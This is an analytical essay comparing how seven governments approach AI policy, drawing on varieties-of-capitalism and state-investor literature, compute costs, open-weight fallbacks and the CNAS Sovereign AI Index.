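Hall and Soskice, in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), start with companies rather than governments. Every company needs skilled workers, money and reliable suppliers. In a liberal market economy, such as the United States or Britain, companies get these mostly through competition and formal contracts. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany, they rely more on lasting relationships with investors, trade unions and other companies.

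Hall and Soskice expect liberal economies to be better at radical innovation, meaning entirely new products. An American company can hire experts for a risky project and dismiss them if it fails, and scientists with a new idea can find venture capital. Coordinated economies should be better at steadily improving existing products, because workers with secure jobs and deep knowledge of one industry have more reason to suggest improvements. Patents in 30 fields of technology fitted this pattern, with Germany specialising in roughly the fields where the United States did not. For AI, the theory predicts that American companies will build the leading models and German ones will fit AI into cars and machine tools, but it is much less useful for predicting what governments will do.

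*MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), by the political scientist Chalmers Johnson, made "developmental state" a standard term. Johnson contrasted the American government, which mostly set rules for competition, with the Japanese government, which chose industries to build up. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, steered credit and foreign technology towards those industries, while the companies stayed private. A developmental state would therefore be likely to respond to AI with a lead agency, targets and cheap capital.

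Hall and Soskice are more sceptical of MITI. They argue that its joint research projects had very limited success because competitors in the same industry would not share serious research. Rapidus, the Japanese chipmaker, may avoid this problem because its eight founding companies come mostly from different industries.

*Leviathan in Business* (Musacchio and Lazzarini, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of state investor. A majority investor controls companies, usually by appointing their directors and managers. A minority investor buys smaller stakes or lends money through development banks, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. *Leviathan Evolving* (Musacchio and Lazzarini, 2013) describes an older type, in which the government both owned and managed companies. That type reached a crisis in the 1980s because politicians had made it too costly by using the companies for political and social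 goals. For AI, this suggests that states will mostly buy stakes and leave the managers in place.

These categories do not cover every country well. Hall and Soskice wrote mainly about rich economies, and Schneider (2007), in *Comparing Capitalisms*, added two more types, one in which economic relationships rest mainly on trust and another in which they rest mainly on command.

### Seven approaches side by side

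The table gives each government's main approach in late 2026, though all of them use several instruments.

| | Main instrument | What the state owns | Who decides on release | Source of capital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Case-by-case pressure through export law, contracts and share deals | Stakes in about 40 companies, including Intel, but no frontier developer | Developer, unless officials intervene | Technology companies, investors and lenders | Unpredictable decisions |
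| China | Plans, state funds and approval of public services | Chip-fund holdings, state telecoms companies, small stakes in developers | Internet regulator, for public services | Private companies and the state | Too few advanced chips |
| EU | The AI Act | Shared supercomputers | Developer, but the Commission can withdraw a model | Public budgets and private consortia | Few frontier developers |
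| Gulf states | State investment funds | Most of Humain, small stakes in American developers | For imported models, the developer and Washington | Mostly oil and gas income | American chip licences |
| India | Subsidised chip rental | Little under its main programme | Developer | Cloud companies, with public subsidy | Foreign chips and a small budget |
| South Korea | Contest between developers, and a growth fund | Any shares the fund buys | Developer | Companies and state-guaranteed bonds | Foreign chips |
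| Japan | Conditional support for one chipmaker | Shares in Rapidus and a golden share | Developer | Mostly public money, for Rapidus | No second company to switch to |

India, South Korea and Japan do not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

### The United States and China depart from their models

In 2026 the American federal government dealt with individual AI models by letter and by request. From Johnson's account of the American state, one would expect a general AI law instead, with published limits that an agency applies to everyone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that federal policy was meanwhile moving towards deregulation. The two trends may be connected, since alarmed officials had no AI law to apply and had to improvise with other powers.

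American companies still behave much as Hall and Soskice would predict. Researchers change employers easily, and investors put enormous sums into risky projects.

The United States has not become a developmental state either. A developmental state makes its help depend on results, whereas the Intel deal released the company from most of its earlier obligations. The US government looks more like a minority investor. Musacchio and Lazzarini's figures for 2005 show 33 minority holdings in France and 20 in Germany, so the 41 federal stakes that the Cato Institute counted in late 2026 would not be unusual in Europe. However, the two counts use different definitions, and the American economy is several times larger than that of either country.

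China departs from its model in the opposite direction, toward less state ownership. Musacchio and Lazzarini estimated that around 2010, companies in which the state held shares made up about 70 percent of the value of China's stock market. They also found that the Chinese state tended to hold larger stakes in big listed companies than the governments of Brazil, Russia and India did. Yet state investors appear to own less than 5 percent of DeepSeek.

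The Cairo Review describes this restraint as deliberate, and notes that a 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed the place of private companies in the Chinese system. But some of it may be accidental, because DeepSeek was already strong enough to set the terms when the state's funds first invested.

The United States and China now look fairly similar in that private companies build the best models and officials bargain with those companies one at a time. The larger difference is what a company can do when it loses. Anthropic publicly criticised the Pentagon, sued it in two courts and won in one. It is hard to find a Chinese developer that has openly challenged a regulator in this way.

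### Powers over developers based elsewhere

The European Commission's powers under the AI Act apply to any frontier developer that sells in the EU. No other authority in the table has such broad powers under a law written for AI, but nearly all the developers the Commission oversees are American or Chinese. The French company Mistral is the main exception.

The Commission can use these powers to keep a foreign model out of Europe, but not to make a developer offer one there. Withdrawing a widely used model would hurt European customers, much as the Fable 5 shutdown did, so the Commission may be especially reluctant to use the powers on the models that businesses rely on most.

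The AI Act explains at most a small part of the shortage of European AI developers, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when American companies were already far ahead. Critics often blame regulation, and companies may have held back earlier because they expected strict rules. Older laws on data and employment may also have played a part. But a lack of chips would hold developers back under any law, and the EU has only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, against 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China, according to Abecassis and colleagues.

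### Running a model and training one

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a company that makes advanced chips. For them, *Sovereign by necessity?* distinguishes running a model on national computers from training one at the frontier. It estimates that a domestic system for running models for government and essential services would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an existing model to a national language costs less than $10 million. Training a single frontier model in late 2027 may cost $1 billion to $3 billion, and a country that wanted to keep up would soon have to pay for another.

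A state can run a model without its developer's help if the model is open-weight (anyone can download its files). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. At the prices used earlier, those chips would cost roughly $2.3 million to $3.6 million. Almost any government could afford that, although one installation could serve only a limited number of users.

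The fallback is also weaker than the best closed models at some tasks. British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5 with their safeguards switched off. A country that relied on Kimi K3 to find weaknesses in its own networks might therefore miss some that an attacker with a better model could find.

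Open models can become unavailable too. In July 2026, technology companies lobbied Washington after reports that it might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. China could also stop its companies from publishing new ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises governments to keep copies of the model files on their own machines, use at least two independent suppliers, and regularly practise switching to the fallback.

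The paper compares this dependence with satellite navigation. Despite decades of alliance, Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny its allies GPS in a crisis. The comparison explains why promises from Washington may not reassure anyone, but it makes independence in AI look easier than it is. A national AI model can fall behind within months, whereas Galileo's satellites do much the same job for years.

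The June 2026 directive lasted less than three weeks and may never be repeated. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to oppose another shutdown. The paper acknowledges that it generalises from a single case, but argues that governments tend to reuse powers that have worked before. The November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies suggests that the US government is still willing to restrict remote access, though it targets China rather than allies.

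Dependent states could also bargain with the United States for published criteria, advance warning and exemptions for allies. Countries with something the United States needs, such as the Netherlands, would have the best chance of getting them. Joshi (2026) studies India and the United Arab Emirates in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* and concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not simply depend on the United States or China.

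### What the CNAS index counts

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks what governments outside the United States and China are building. It does not score or rank countries. To be included, a project must have documented government support, an explicit national purpose, and a real investment in computing, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million to a computing project or $250,000 to a model or dataset. Computing projects must also be in the country or region they serve.

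The first edition of the index, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* in Consensus Drift, a newsletter by one of the index's authors. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the August update listed 184 in 67 countries. India had the most, with 11, and 40 percent of the countries had only one. In February, before the Fable 5 directive, CNAS (2026) had argued that many governments were protecting themselves against a change in American rules.

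Most of these projects still depend on foreign companies. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the computing projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. But the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between the two editions.

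More countries are also training models from scratch, but they still need foreign chips. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 for South Korea's national contest on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s over about 73 days. The model uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 2 × 10²⁴ training calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 250 times as many.

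The index is better for seeing who works with whom than for judging how much capacity a country has. It counts a $4.2 million computing project at the University of Cape Town and Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion AI cloud as one project each. The spending totals are also hard to compare because they mix announced plans with actual spending. CNAS lists just over 4,000 Nvidia chips for the Abu Dhabi project. At the data centre prices used earlier, $3.54 billion would pay for about 23,000 to 32,000 chips, so the budget probably covers much besides chips.

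### Can a national model explain the results?

The table is not enough evidence that free markets caused American success or that planning caused Chinese success. The countries also differ in wealth, chip access, number of researchers and market size, and seven rows are too few to hold those differences constant.

A liberal market economy was evidently not enough to give Britain an independent frontier developer. Britain also has strong universities and shares a language with the United States, and DeepMind began in London. But DeepMind now belongs to Google's parent company, and *Sovereign by necessity?* treats its best models as American products. China does not have a liberal economy, yet several of its developers are close to the frontier.

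The patent evidence has a similar weakness. In 2004 the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor tested Hall and Soskice's claim on a larger dataset and found that support for it depended heavily on including the United States. If the United States is unusual, its lead in AI is weak evidence about liberal economies in general.

The Chinese case is also hard to interpret. If Chinese developers come close to American ones with a fifth of the compute, the reason could be good state planning. They may also have learned from published American research, trained their models on the outputs of American ones, or rented chips abroad that are left out of the national totals. Planning is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund.

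A country's position in AI may also be a cause of its policy rather than a result. The EU may find strict rules easier to adopt because it has few frontier developers to lose, and the Gulf states may buy shares because they have money to invest and few researchers.

Comparisons between companies in the same country are more informative, because the companies share a government and an economy. In *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder*, Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio followed listed companies in Brazil and found that minority stakes held by the state's development bank raised the companies' return on assets. They suggest that such stakes help where weak institutions make doing business expensive. That could apply to a young Indian developer, but much less to OpenAI, which can raise billions from private investors.

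There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Brazilian study for AI, but smaller comparisons are possible. South Korea's contest, for example, produces scores for several teams working under the same rules. The ministry could also follow the teams it rejected, to see how much difference the public chips and data made.
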